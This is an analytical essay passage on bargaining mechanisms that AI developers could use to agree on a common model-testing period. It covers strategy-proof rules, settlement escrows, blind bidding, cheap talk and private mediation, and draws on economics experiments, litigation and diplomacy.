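This rule is strategy-proof, which means no party can gain by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. That is a stronger guarantee than honesty in equilibrium, because developers don't need to guess their rivals' positions or trust them to be honest. The guarantee requires each developer's preferences to be single-peaked, so that the developer has one favourite level and, of any two levels on the same side of it, prefers the closer one. A developer that liked 2 weeks or 10 weeks but hated 6 would break this condition.

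The lowest-level rule belongs to a family that Moulin identified in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980). Suppose a rule uses only the parties' favourite levels, treats the parties alike and never chooses a level when everyone prefers another. It is strategy-proof only if it adds fixed numbers, one fewer than there are parties, to the list of reports and takes the median of the combined list. Weymark restates this result in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (2011).

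With three developers, the organiser chooses two fixed numbers before seeing any reports:

| Fixed numbers | Full list, in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, 5, 7, 10 | 5 weeks |
| 6 and 6 | 5, 6, 6, 7, 10 | 6 weeks |
| 0 and 52 | 0, 5, 7, 10, 52 | 7 weeks |

Two zeros give the lowest-level rule, which suits a voluntary agreement because no developer has to do more than it proposed. The last row is the ordinary median of the developers' favourites, but its result of 7 weeks is above C's ceiling of 6, so C would leave.

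The drawback is that honest answers can still lead to a weak commitment, because the least willing developer sets the level for everyone. If each developer's preference were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12 weeks, the lowest would average 3 weeks with three developers, 2 with five and 1 with eleven.

The guarantee also fails if a developer is allowed to leave because the level is too low. Suppose C's favourite drops to 3 weeks, while A still refuses anything under 4. The rule gives 3, and A leaves. If C would rather test for 4 weeks alongside A than for 3 weeks with A free to race, C should report 4, overstating its willingness to save the deal. But C has to guess A's floor. If it guesses too low, A leaves anyway, and if it guesses too high, C tests for longer than it had to. Once A realises that C will accept longer testing to keep it in the deal, A can pretend that its floor is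 6, which is shading again.

The organiser could reduce this problem by announcing a minimum of 4 weeks and asking each developer either to name a period at least that long or to stay out. C could then choose 4 without guessing. But the organiser would need some idea of A's floor, which A has a reason to exaggerate.

Side payments give developers a reason to misreport again. If C expects A to offer computing power for every week above C's report, C gains by reporting less than 5. Unequal duties can have the same effect, because when developers negotiate a separate number of weeks for each company, every company wants a small number for itself and large numbers for its rivals. Fixing a formula beforehand is safer because it leaves only one number to choose. For instance, the developers could agree that the company with the most capable model tests for twice as long as the others, and then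 choose the basic period. But they might argue just as hard over the formula.

### Common commitments in the laboratory

Climate economists have studied a similar question, and some propose that countries negotiate a single minimum carbon price instead of a separate target for each country. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) tested the idea with 500 participants in Munich, without mentioning climate change to them.

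Participants played in groups of four. Each received between 80 and 200 units and could invest some of them in a common project. Each unit invested cost the investor 1 and returned 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 to that person, depending on their role, so anyone who invested alone lost money. But each unit returned 2.2 to the group until total investment reached 300, the best level for the group.

Before investing, participants chose whether to join a three-minute negotiation. Schmidt and Ockenfels compared three forms of negotiation. In one, each person made an individual commitment. In another, the negotiators had to agree unanimously on a list with a separate figure for each of them. In the third, each proposed a common minimum, and the lowest proposal applied to every negotiator.

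A common minimum set by the lowest proposal changes the incentives, because each person then does best by proposing the level they would like everybody to meet. Suppose all four people join and one of them has made the lowest proposal. If that person raises it by one unit, all four invest one more unit. Even someone who gets back only 0.4 per unit then receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 for the 1 they put in. If only two people join, the same person gets back just 0.8 and prefers a minimum of zero. This is a good reason for a developer's conditional offer to state how many others must join.

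Each figure below is a percentage of the best level, averaged over everyone in the group, including those who stayed out of the negotiation.

| Form of negotiation | Committed, enforced | Invested, enforced | Promised, not enforced | Invested, not enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 40% | 45% | 65% | 34% |
| Separate figures, unanimous | 33% | 48% | 25% | 34% |
| Common minimum | 73% | 83% | 78% | 52% |

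With enforcement, the common minimum produced nearly twice as much investment as the other forms. Even without enforcement, it produced more investment than the others did with it. Only 43% of the negotiations over separate figures ended in agreement, although the groups that agreed committed to 87% of the best level on average. Participation was high under all three forms, at 82% for the common minimum, 83% for individual commitments and 88% for separate figures.

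The common minimum no longer outperformed separate figures when Schmidt and Ockenfels gave all four participants the same endowments and returns. Investment was 57% under the common minimum and 58% under separate figures, because equal shares were the obvious choice under both. Frontier developers differ in size, money and technical position, so the experiment with unequal participants is the closer comparison.

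The experiment is still only a distant parallel to negotiations among AI developers. Participants knew one another's payoffs and watched the proposals change on a screen, so it tested the form of the commitment, not whether people would reveal private information. The typical participant was a student in their twenties who earned about €20. Schmidt and Ockenfels warn that changing the form of negotiation will not automatically increase cooperation outside the laboratory. They also accept that a worldwide minimum would let the most reluctant country hold back everyone else, and favour starting with a club of major economies. The developers could similarly start without E, the company in the earlier example that refuses every deal.

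### When many parties have a veto

Adding parties lowers the common level and also makes honest bargaining harder. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studies a yes-or-no decision that requires everyone's agreement. Each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose, and these values are independent. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the chance of reaching a yes that would benefit the group falls towards zero as the number of parties grows. In one example, this happens even though everyone knows that yes is the right decision.

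A company might understate how much it would benefit from a shared project to avoid paying for it. Suppose a shared testing centre costs 40 per company, and each company's benefit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The more benefit a company reports, the more it pays, and the centre goes ahead if the reported benefits cover the total cost. A company that would gain 50 might then report 0.

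With 100 companies, the centre is more than 99.9% likely to go ahead whether or not that company lies, provided the others are honest. The lie saves money at almost no risk. But the others can reason the same way, and if they all report 0, the centre won't go ahead. With five companies, the lie is much less attractive because it cuts the chance of the centre going ahead from 80% to 50%.

The number of frontier developers is closer to five than to a hundred, so each knows that its own answer could easily decide the matter. They can also leave a company out, as the elimination procedure does, so one refusal need not stop the rest. The theorem requires the parties' values to be independent, and the developers' values are not if fear of the same risks moves them all. Bargaining among five companies would still not be easy, since even two-party bargaining loses some deals. But the limiting result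 for very large groups is weak evidence of how often a handful of developers would fail to agree.

### False willingness and talk that binds nobody

Some developers may instead overstate what they would agree to. A company that expects the talks to fail can offer a long testing period to appear responsible and perhaps persuade officials to delay a law. It may also hope to learn its rivals' real positions or get them to slow down first. The company loses nothing by overstating its willingness if its offer isn't binding.

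The Munich experiment gives some evidence of this. People who made individual promises promised 65% without enforcement and 40% with it, but invested 34% without enforcement and 45% with it. Under the common minimum, people promised 78% and invested 52%. Many people kept their word at some cost to themselves, which self-interest alone would not predict, but the promises were a poor guide to how much people would invest.

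Strategy-proof rules don't completely prevent misreporting. If A knows that C will report 5 weeks, A can report 50 instead of its real favourite of 10, and the result will still be 5. A loses nothing by exaggerating, and it would look generous if the report leaked. A mediator should therefore be careful about treating a high report as evidence of what A would do if C changed its mind.

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain that such statements can still be informative if misleading the listener would hurt the speaker. A job applicant who would be miserable in a post beyond her abilities has a reason to describe them accurately. If the harder post pays more and nobody checks her work, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer should ignore the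 claim.

When interests conflict only partly, a vague statement can be more credible than an exact one. For example, an applicant may be tempted to exaggerate slightly but not to claim a much higher category. Similarly, C might credibly tell a mediator that it could wait "weeks, not months" even if nobody would believe its claim that 5 weeks was the absolute limit.

Non-binding talk can also affect whether serious bargaining happens. In *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989), a buyer and a seller can each say whether they are keen before making sealed offers. Saying "keen" makes further bargaining more likely but weakens the speaker's position on price. A party with a lot to gain accepts the weaker position, while one with little to gain would rather protect its price. Their statements are therefore partly credible, even though both would like to seem reluctant.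 Adding talk only creates another bargaining procedure, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit still applies in equilibrium.

Online sellers face a similar choice. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019) studied millions of online negotiations in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* and found that items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. They argue that some sellers use round numbers to show they would accept less for a quick sale. A developer that told a mediator it was eager for a deal might likewise be more likely to get one, but on worse terms.

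In experiments, people often do better than the theory allows. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002), Valley, Thompson and colleagues let buyers and sellers talk before submitting sealed bids. The pairs got more of the possible gains than any equilibrium permits, especially when they talked face to face. Many pairs agreed on a single price that reflected both their values, and then both bid that price. One explanation, from Saran's *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining*, is that a small proportion of people who always tell the truth may be enough to raise the results above the theoretical limit.

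It is unclear whether companies would be as candid as negotiators in a laboratory. Two strangers who have just met there can decide on the spot to be honest, whereas a company's representative may arrive with a position that lawyers and a board have already approved. But the developers will meet again, and a company caught lying may find it harder to make the next deal.

What the mediator asks about also matters. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) studies a seller who can commit to posted prices but to nothing else. It proves that when only one good is for sale, talking beforehand cannot raise either side's expected gain, because the buyer will always say whatever produces the lowest price. Talk can help when there are several goods, when the parties trade repeatedly, or when the seller knows something that affects the good's value to the buyer.

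In one of their examples, a car dealer has one car, either red or blue, and the buyer says which colour they prefer before learning the car's colour. Some buyers want only their favourite colour, while others will pay almost as much for either. Lying about colour gains the buyer nothing, so the dealer can use the answer to set a better price. The dealer's average profit rises from $8 to $9, and the buyer's average gain rises from $0.50 to $2.

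A mediator might therefore learn more by asking C to choose between a longer wait and closer inspection than by asking for the longest wait it would accept. C may have little reason to lie about which it dislikes less, but it would still have to consider how A could use the answer. In another of Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser's examples, a seller with two goods asks which one the buyer values more, and the honest answer raises the seller's average profit by $4, entirely at the buyer's expense.

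## How a sealed-offer round works

Each developer in a sealed-offer round answers one narrow question, so the developers have to settle everything else first. A round on the common testing period could run as follows.

1. A, B and C agree on every part of the commitment except the number of weeks, which stays blank.
2. They agree on the rule. The organiser will report a deal if the highest floor is no higher than the lowest ceiling, and the testing period will be halfway between the two. They also decide how many rounds to hold, whether the offers bind them and exactly what the organiser will announce.
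3. Each developer submits a floor and a ceiling by the same deadline, so that nobody can react to anyone else's offer. Here they submit the ranges from the earlier example.
4. The organiser compares the offers. The highest floor is A's 4 weeks and the lowest ceiling is C's 6, so the period is 5 weeks.
5. The organiser tells all three developers the result at the same moment and then destroys the offers. If C's ceiling had been 3 weeks, the organiser would have announced "no agreement" and nothing more.

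Destroying the offers in the last step prevents anyone from stealing or leaking them later, but it also prevents anyone from checking that the organiser applied the rule correctly. Each developer could keep a sealed copy of its own offer for that check, and encryption provides other ways to do it. Lawyers for companies already facing an antitrust suit may also refuse to let them destroy anything.

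The procedure comes from litigation. Government Technology's *Virtual Arbitration* describes how Charlie Brofman, then a trial lawyer, reached an impasse over an insurance claim in 1995. The demand stood at $1 million, both sides knew the case was worth far less, and neither would name a realistic figure. The two lawyers each wrote their limit on a slip of paper and gave it to a court clerk. The clerk was to give a thumbs-up if the figures were within a few thousand dollars of each other, and destroy the slips if not. The figures were less than $1,000 apart, so the lawyers split the difference and settled within minutes.

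### Why secrecy can make offers more reasonable

In the same year, *Settlement Escrows* (Gertner and Miller, 1995) proposed that courts offer something similar as a routine service. In a settlement escrow, a clerk accepts a secret offer from each side of a lawsuit. If the defendant offers at least as much as the plaintiff demands, the case settles at the midpoint. Otherwise the clerk reports only that there is no settlement, without revealing whether either side made an offer. The parties can still bargain in the ordinary way before and afterwards.

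They argue that a reasonable offer can hurt the person who makes it. A plaintiff who openly asks for a modest sum suggests that her injuries are mild. The defendant then expects to lose less at trial and lowers what he is willing to pay, so lawyers often avoid making the first offer. The same could happen to C. If it openly proposed a short testing period because it had a strong model nearly ready, A might decide that it was too risky to wait at all.

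An escrow reduces the damage because a defendant learns nothing about the plaintiff's offer unless he makes a serious one himself. If the two offers match, the case has already settled, so he can't use what he has learned to push the price down.

Gertner and Miller support the argument with a model. As an illustration, suppose a plaintiff's damages could be anything from $100,000 to $200,000. Only she knows the amount, and the defendant is certain to lose at trial. Each side spends $5,000 if they don't settle immediately and another $10,000 if they go to trial.

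Without an escrow, no plaintiff settles early, because the defendant would treat an early demand as a sign of low damages and reply with a lower offer. The defendant waits, then offers $110,000. Only plaintiffs with damages below $120,000 accept, so 80% of cases go to trial. With an escrow, there is an equilibrium in which the defendant and every plaintiff with damages below $120,000 submit $125,000, and those cases settle at once. The defendant later offers the remaining plaintiffs $130,000, and another 20% of all plaintiffs accept. Only 60% of cases go to trial, and each side's average costs fall from $13,000 to $10,000.

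But the model also has an equilibrium in which nobody uses the escrow, since an offer is useless if the other side doesn't submit one. Something like this may have happened in Nebraska, which from 2001 let litigants in civil cases about money use a court escrow. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) reports that litigants deposited 252 offers and settled one case, apparently because most offers got no reply. The state ended the programme in 2004.

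Laboratory results are more encouraging. Babcock and Landeo (2004), in a paper also called *Settlement escrows*, had students at Carnegie Mellon University bargain under a version of the Gertner–Miller model, with and without an escrow. When one side had information that the other lacked, significantly more pairs settled if they could use the escrow. The outcomes also represented a larger share of the true damage. However, the students knew that their partner had the same escrow available, whereas a Nebraska litigant could not be sure that the other lawyer would use it.

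Suggesting an escrow can look like weakness, because people with weak cases have the most to gain from one. Gertner and Miller therefore wanted courts to set up escrows automatically. An organiser could do the same by inviting all the developers to a round on a fixed date, so that no company had to propose it. A developer could keep taking a tough line in public while privately giving the organiser a more realistic figure.

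### Blind bidding as a business

Brofman later co-founded Cybersettle, an online service that automated the clerk's job. Lawyers call this method blind bidding. Each side enters up to three figures, and the software compares them one pair at a time. If an offer meets or exceeds the demand it is paired with, the case settles halfway between the two. If none does, the parties can start again as often as they like.

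New York City, which receives about 24,000 claims a year, began using the service in February 2004. Michael Aaronson, who ran its claims bureau, told Government Technology that the city had been reluctant to name its best figure before a lawsuit, because that figure would become the starting point if the case went to court. The city reached about 200 settlements in about the first 90 days, at an average of just over $11,000. Similar claims that went to litigation cost about $27,500 each.

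That difference is weak evidence of savings. People with small or doubtful claims may be the most willing to settle online, and some would have settled by telephone anyway. Claims Journal (2004) reported at the launch that the city intended to study the system for two years, but the early figures came with no comparison group. Cybersettle's own claim that about 60% of cases settled within 60 days also lacks one.

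Cybersettle never let the settlement exceed the plaintiff's demand by more than 20%. In an example that Ayres and Unkovic cite, a defendant offers $100,000 and a plaintiff demands $5,000, so the case settles for $6,000 instead of the midpoint of $52,500. The cap protects a generous defendant, but it gives the plaintiff a strong reason to demand more. Deffains and Gabuthy (2005) concluded in *Efficiency of Online Dispute Resolution* that Cybersettle's system caused important inefficiencies.

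### Settling near misses

Letting a deal fail because two offers are slightly apart seems wasteful, but if a round tolerates a small gap, people adjust their bids to allow for it. Brofman's clerk was willing to overlook a few thousand dollars, and some online services settle a case if the plaintiff's demand is no more than 30% above the defendant's offer.

In *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?*, Gabuthy and Marchand (2004) calculated how much a tolerance for near misses lowers a defendant's best offer. Under the rule they studied, the defendant pays the plaintiff's demand if his offer is at least that high. If his offer falls short by no more than the tolerance, he pays the midpoint between the two. With no tolerance, a defendant willing to pay 90 should offer 90, because his offer doesn't affect the price. With a tolerance of 30%, his best offer falls to about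 71. He can then settle with a plaintiff who demands up to about 92, so the tolerance adds almost nothing to the range of possible deals.

Participants then bargained for 40 rounds, with a tolerance of either zero or 30%. The tolerance made people bid more aggressively and did not produce more agreements, although the effect was weaker when disagreement was a more serious threat. Gabuthy, Jacquemet and Marchand (2008) reached the same main conclusion in the published version.

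A newer experiment may qualify this. In *Online Dispute Resolution*, Hakimov (2026) compares direct bargaining with three sealed procedures. Pairs of participants divide 100 points, and each person has a private amount to fall back on. In one procedure, if the two requests add up to more than 100, an algorithm uses them to estimate both fallback amounts and may recommend a compromise, which either person can reject. The trial register doesn't yet include agreement rates, but according to a July update, requests under the algorithm did not differ significantly from those in an ordinary sealed round. Participants played only four rounds, which may have been too few for them to learn to exploit the algorithm.

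With developers, it is safer for the organiser to announce that near misses count as failures and to enforce that rule. If A and C expect the organiser to bridge a one-week gap, each has a reason to create one.

### What each announcement reveals

Suppose only A and C take part, and A's floor is 4 weeks. The table shows what A can work out about C's ceiling from different announcements, ignoring the unlikely case that C wants more than 12 weeks.

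| C's ceiling | Announcement | What A learns about C's ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | "A deal is possible" | It is at least 4 weeks |
| 6 weeks | "The period is 5 weeks" | It is exactly 6 weeks |
| 3 weeks | "No agreement" | It is below 4 weeks |
| 3 weeks | "You are 1 week apart" | It is exactly 3 weeks |

A can work out C's ceiling from the midpoint because A knows its own floor. If A's floor is 4 and the midpoint is 5, C's ceiling must be 6. C can work out A's floor in the same way. These are the figures the developers submitted, so a developer that shaded its figure would keep its real limit hidden.

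Announcing the size of the gap is worse than announcing the midpoint, because the developers learn each other's figures while they still have no deal. Announcing only "yes" reveals much less, but the developers then have to bargain over the number of weeks, which brings back the difficulties that secrecy was meant to avoid.

The organiser could instead name a period beforehand, such as 5 weeks, and ask each developer to accept or reject it. Like the fixed price described earlier, this gives developers no reason to lie if the only alternative is no deal, but the organiser would have to guess a period inside the zone of agreement. A proposal of 8 weeks would fail even though 4 to 6 weeks would suit everyone.

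Even a bare "no" can affect later bargaining. In the lawsuit example, when the escrow produces no settlement, the defendant realises that the plaintiff's damages are at least $120,000 and raises his later offer from $110,000 to $130,000. Gertner and Miller acknowledge that this gives a plaintiff with low damages some reason to hold back from the escrow to appear stronger than she is.

A third participant makes a "no" more ambiguous. If A, B and C fail to agree, A can't tell whether B or C had the low ceiling, or whether their offers were incompatible with each other. That protection disappears if B tells A what it submitted.

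### Finding a rival's limit by repeated questions

A developer learns far more from yes-or-no answers when it can ask repeatedly. Suppose C's ceiling is still 6 weeks, or about 1.4 months, on a scale from 0 to 12 months. The offers are not binding, and A submits a different floor each time while C leaves its offer unchanged.

| Round | A's floor, in months | Result | C's ceiling, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
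| 1 | 6 | No | 0 to 6 |
| 2 | 3 | No | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | No | 0 to 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 to 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.125 | Yes | 1.125 to 1.5 |

Each answer halves the range, so after n rounds it is 12/2ⁿ months wide. After five rounds it is 12/32 of a month wide, or about 11 days. By then A knows almost exactly how long C can wait, and A has not revealed its own floor or agreed to anything.

Student dating services that work on the same principle, revealing one person's interest in another only if it is mutual, have a similar weakness. Someone can list every classmate, whether or not they are interested, to find out who listed them. Ayres and Unkovic report that 773 people at Yale submitted 5,143 names in 2004, an average of more than six each. Another service makes this tactic harder by allowing only five names. If a developer could later withdraw, it could get information in the same way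 by saying that it would join any group.

### Remedies and their costs

Binding offers would stop A from using the sequence in the table, because the "yes" in round 4 would commit it to a deal. But A could start at 6 months and lower its offer a little each round. A would still learn from each "no" that C's ceiling was below that offer, and the first "yes" would come at an offer close to the ceiling. To prevent this, the organiser also has to limit the number of rounds.

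A binding offer also needs more preparation. A company's board would have to approve the full text before knowing whether anyone else would accept it, and a mistake in the text could be expensive. As a compromise, the offers could bind the developers only to open formal talks on the announced terms, and any developer that refused to do so would lose a deposit. The deposit would make false offers less attractive, but a company that wanted the information badly enough could still make a false offer and accept the loss.

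Holding a single round also gives the parties a reason to make a reasonable offer immediately. Gertner and Miller point out that parties who expect a second chance can be aggressive in the first round and save their reasonable offer for later. Both sides may then waste the first round. But with only one round, nobody can correct a mistake or respond to events. Gertner and Miller would allow another round once the parties had learned something new, and would hold rounds just before expensive stages of a case. For developers, a natural time would be before a large training run, or after a safety test had changed what they knew about the risks.

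Fees for each extra round would discourage casual probing. But a fee that deters someone with a $10,000 injury claim would do little to deter a frontier developer, and one large enough to do so might keep smaller companies away.

An outside funder could instead pay a bonus for reaching a deal. Like the subsidy described earlier, a large enough bonus makes honesty the best strategy. But Parco and Murphy (2012), in *Resistance to truthful revelation in bargaining*, found that people still shaded their offers even then. Earlier work found that a bonus made bargaining more efficient, so it might still help, but an organiser shouldn't assume that the offers are honest.

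### Offers on more than one issue

A round that covers only the length of testing can miss a deal that depends on another term. Suppose A wants at least 4 weeks of testing if outside inspectors are present and at least 7 if they aren't, while C would accept up to 5 weeks with inspectors and up to 6 without. They could agree on 4 to 5 weeks with inspectors, but no length would suit both without them, so a round that left inspectors out would fail.

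Gertner and Miller suggest a menu for such cases. The parties make a separate offer for each version of the agreement and rank the versions, and the organiser chooses the highest-ranked one on which the offers cross. The developers would need a rule for combining their rankings, and each could gain by misreporting its own. The menu also grows quickly, since three kinds of inspection, three durations and two definitions of a covered model make 18 versions, each needing its own floor and ceiling.

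For this reason, Gertner and Miller thought escrows unsuitable for most labour disputes until only one or two points remained. Developers might use a sealed round late, to settle a number after they have agreed on the text. An earlier round would need a simpler question, such as whether each company would accept one complete draft.

### From lawsuits to safety terms

Litigants who don't settle face a trial, which costs both sides money and gives them a reason to compromise. Developers can carry on as before if they don't agree, because no judge will set a testing period for them and no court date forces them to decide. A developer may therefore leave the organiser's invitation unanswered, as many Nebraska litigants seem to have done.

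A money settlement is also easy to carry out. The defendant pays, the plaintiff drops the claim, and a court can enforce the terms. Developers only start carrying out a promise to test every new model for 5 weeks after the round ends, and the promise's value to A depends on whether C keeps it.

The argument that a successful match reveals information too late to be useful is also weaker for developers. An injured pedestrian will probably never bargain with the city again, but A and C will have to renew their agreement, perhaps within a year. If A learned from the first midpoint that C could accept 6 weeks, A can demand 6 next time. C might understate its ceiling in the first round for that reason alone.

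Gertner and Miller thought escrows could include several parties, but they had not worked out the details and expected some parties to free-ride. This could be a serious problem among developers. If C expects A and B to make a deal without it, C may report a ceiling of 3 weeks when it could accept 6, then benefit from their caution while moving faster itself. Making any deal conditional on all three joining would remove this temptation but give each developer a veto.

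## Private sessions with a mediator

If C submits a ceiling of 3 weeks in a sealed round, nobody can tell from the number whether C has a product to ship, distrusts the inspectors or hopes to free-ride, but a mediator can ask C about its reasons in a private session.

Suppose A, B and C have just failed to agree because A's floor is 4 weeks and C's ceiling is 3. A mediator could then proceed as follows.

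1. The mediator and the developers sign the same ground rules, covering who attends, who keeps notes and what the mediator may pass on. The safest default is to repeat nothing without the speaker's permission.
2. The mediator meets each developer separately and asks for the reasons behind its position.
3. The mediator describes hypothetical packages, such as 5 weeks with outside evaluators from July, and asks how the developer would respond. Every developer hears the same list. It includes packages that nobody suggested, so the questions don't give away a rival's position.
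4. After meeting everyone, the mediator writes a single draft. In the next round of meetings the developers criticise it without having to accept or reject it, and the mediator revises it.
5. When more criticism no longer improves the draft, the mediator asks every developer for a yes or no by the same deadline.

A developer can give the mediator partial permission to repeat what it says. C might let the mediator tell others that C wants a later start, but not that C has a strong model nearly ready. C might also let the mediator use the fact about the model in drafting without mentioning it. Even then, the draft can reveal it. If the start date moves from January to April straight after a meeting with C, A may guess that C plans a release in March. The mediator should therefore revise the draft only after a full round of meetings, and change several clauses at once.

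In this example, A might explain that it wants 4 weeks because it expects C's staff to test carelessly. A would accept 3 weeks if outside evaluators did the testing. C might say that it doesn't mind evaluators as long as they work on its premises. B accepts anything from 2 to 8 weeks, so all three could agree on 3 weeks with outside evaluators. A sealed round with a menu of versions would have found this deal only if somebody had thought to include it.

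C can still lie about its reasons, but the mediator can test a false reason more easily than a false number. If C says it won't go above 3 weeks because of a product launch in March, the mediator can offer a start in April. If C still refuses, the launch was not the real obstacle.

Repeated meetings may also help a company that hasn't yet worked out what it could accept. In *Shuttle Diplomacy*, Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024) model a mediator who goes back and forth between two parties, gradually helping each discover what a settlement is worth to it. They show that this always allows an efficient settlement, while a one-off procedure does not. Myerson and Satterthwaite's traders, by contrast, know their own values from the start.

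### Confessionals in diplomacy

Diplomats call private sessions with a mediator "confessionals". EU member states take turns holding the presidency of the Council of the European Union for six months each, and the presiding state's officials chair most of the Council's meetings. When talks stall, these officials may meet each delegation alone to find out what it could really accept. Chairs of World Trade Organization negotiations do the same. According to *The Council Presidency* (Warntjen, 2008), the presidency's central role lets it learn privately what concessions governments would make.

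Tallberg (2002), in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining*, explains why governments tell a chair things that, for bargaining reasons, they hide from one another. A chair they trust can pass on what will not hurt the government that disclosed it and keep the rest private. The chair can also replace competing proposals with a single text.

But chairs have interests of their own. In *The Power of the Presidency*, Tallberg examines Germany's handling of the EU's Agenda 2000 budget talks and France's handling of the 2000 treaty negotiations. He argues that the presidency can make agreements possible while letting the government that holds it influence who gains from them. A later review, *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, finds clear evidence that presidencies can use their control of schedules and proposals to exert this influence, at least to some extent and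 under certain conditions.

How a chair is appointed affects how far they will abuse the position. Tallberg expects a chair who wants re-election to serve the whole group, and a permanent one to be more opportunistic. Under rotation, every government gets a turn at favouring itself. Rotation would work badly for developers, because the first company in the chair would learn all its rivals' limits. They would do better to appoint an outsider for one negotiation, choosing someone who hopes for more such work. They would also have to accept limited oversight of the mediator, since a company that could read the mediator's notes would know what its rivals had said.

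*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) mentions the Camp David talks of September 1978 as an example of shuttle diplomacy. The talks also show how the reasons behind each side's demands can matter more than the demands themselves. Egypt demanded the whole Sinai peninsula, which Israel had occupied since 1967, and Israel wanted to keep part of it. Egypt cared most about sovereignty, while Israel cared most about keeping Egyptian tanks away from its border. US President Jimmy Carter met the two leaders separately for most of the thirteen days, and the Americans carried a single draft back and forth, revising it more than twenty times. The resulting deal returned Sinai to Egypt but kept Egyptian forces out of much of it, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in March 1979. Carter could also offer aid and apply pressure, so the case doesn't show what private meetings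 alone would have achieved.

### Passing on less than the mediator knows

If a party admits weakness to a rival, the rival may demand more. Hörner and colleagues show how a mediator with no money, power or inside knowledge can reduce this problem. Their model concerns war, but it can also describe a race between two developers. The numbers below come from *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020), which turned the model into an experiment.

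A and C have to divide benefits worth 100 points. If they fail to agree, they race, and the total shrinks to 70. Each developer is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. In a race, two equally strong developers get 35 each, while a strong developer facing a weak one gets all 70. A strong developer therefore expects (70 + 35)/2 = 52.5 from racing, so it would refuse an equal split of 50.

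The mediator asks each developer in confidence whether it is strong or weak, then follows a rule that both already know. The table compares this rule with the best result of direct talks in which both developers are truthful.

| Reports | Mediator | Direct talks |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 | 70–30 |
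| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, otherwise quits | 50–50 one time in five, otherwise talks end |
| Chance of agreement | 87.5% | 80% |

A weak developer has no reason to lie to this mediator. If it is honest, it gets 50 against a weak rival and an average of 37.5 against a strong one, for an overall average of 43.75. If it claims to be strong, it gets an average of 62.5 against a weak rival. Against a strong one, it gets 50 half the time and nothing the other half, when the mediator quits, so its overall average is still 43.75.

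A strong developer also has to be willing to accept the 50 from an equal split. Of every 16 strong developers, 8 face a weak rival, and the mediator proposes an equal split to 3 of them. The other 8 face a strong rival, and 4 of them get the same proposal. A strong developer that hears "50–50" therefore has a 3 in 7 chance of facing a weak rival. Racing would give it (3 × 70 + 4 × 35)/7 = 50 on average, so it can accept. If it knew its rival was weak, it would refuse and get 70 by racing.

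In direct talks, a strong developer would know when it faced a weak one and would always insist on 70, so an honest weak developer would average only (50 + 30)/2 = 40. Weak developers would be more tempted to claim strength, so the talks would have to fail more often when both sides claimed it. The mediator gets more honesty and more deals, without saying anything false, by not explaining why it proposed an equal split.

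Hörner and colleagues also prove that, in their model, a mediator who can only propose agreements achieves as many of them as an arbitrator who can impose them. With these numbers, the arbitrator would give a strong developer 62.5 points against a weak one. A strong developer free to refuse would reject 62.5, but the mediator reaches the same average by sometimes proposing 70 and sometimes 50.

The method works only if the mediator really quits, because a mediator who always kept looking for a deal would give weak developers good reason to claim to be strong. Kydd (2003) objects in *Which Side Are You On?* that someone who wants to prevent conflict will not deliberately let talks fail after learning enough to save them. Casella and colleagues think professional mediators with reputations to protect could do so. An organisation that regards an AI race as potentially catastrophic would probably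 find it hardest to quit, even if it had promised to.

In the experiment, a computer played the mediator, so its threat to quit was real. Among the 72 participants who played with these numbers, weak players admitted weakness in 31% of their messages in direct talks and 57% with the computer. But players reached agreement no more often. Some weak players still claimed strength, which made the computer quit more often, and honest strong players rejected more than a third of the equal splits it proposed.

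Those refusals are understandable because accepting 50 is barely worthwhile. If one in ten weak developers claims to be strong, a strong developer offered an equal split can expect about 50.3 from racing and should refuse. A more cautious mediator could propose an equal split to unequal pairs only one time in four, and quit 60% of the time when both developers claimed to be strong. If everyone reported honestly, 85% of talks would then succeed. A strong developer offered 50 would expect only about 48.5 from racing, so it could still accept if a few weak developers lied.

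### When a mediator adds nothing

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) reaches a much less hopeful conclusion about a different kind of secret, where everyone knows how strong A and C are but only C knows how much a race would harm it.

Say the winner of a race gets 100 points, and A has a 40% chance of winning. Racing costs A 10 points and costs C either 10 or 50, with equal probability. C expects 60 − 10 = 50 points from a race if its cost is low, and 60 − 50 = 10 if its cost is high. A makes one final demand. If A asks for 50 points, C always accepts. If A asks for 90, C accepts only when its cost is high; otherwise they race, and A expects 40 − 10 = 30. Asking for 90 gives A an average of (90 + 30)/2 = 60, which is more than 50, so A asks for 90 and half the negotiations fail.

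A mediator can't improve on this by asking C about its cost. If the mediator passes the answer on, C will always claim a low cost, because A will then leave C 50 points instead of 10. If the mediator keeps the answer secret, A knows no more than before and still asks for 90.

Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that a mediator who knows only what the parties reveal can't achieve anything they couldn't achieve by talking directly, if each side's secrets are about its own costs and either side can always choose to fight. This holds whatever the mediator wants and however many private meetings take place.

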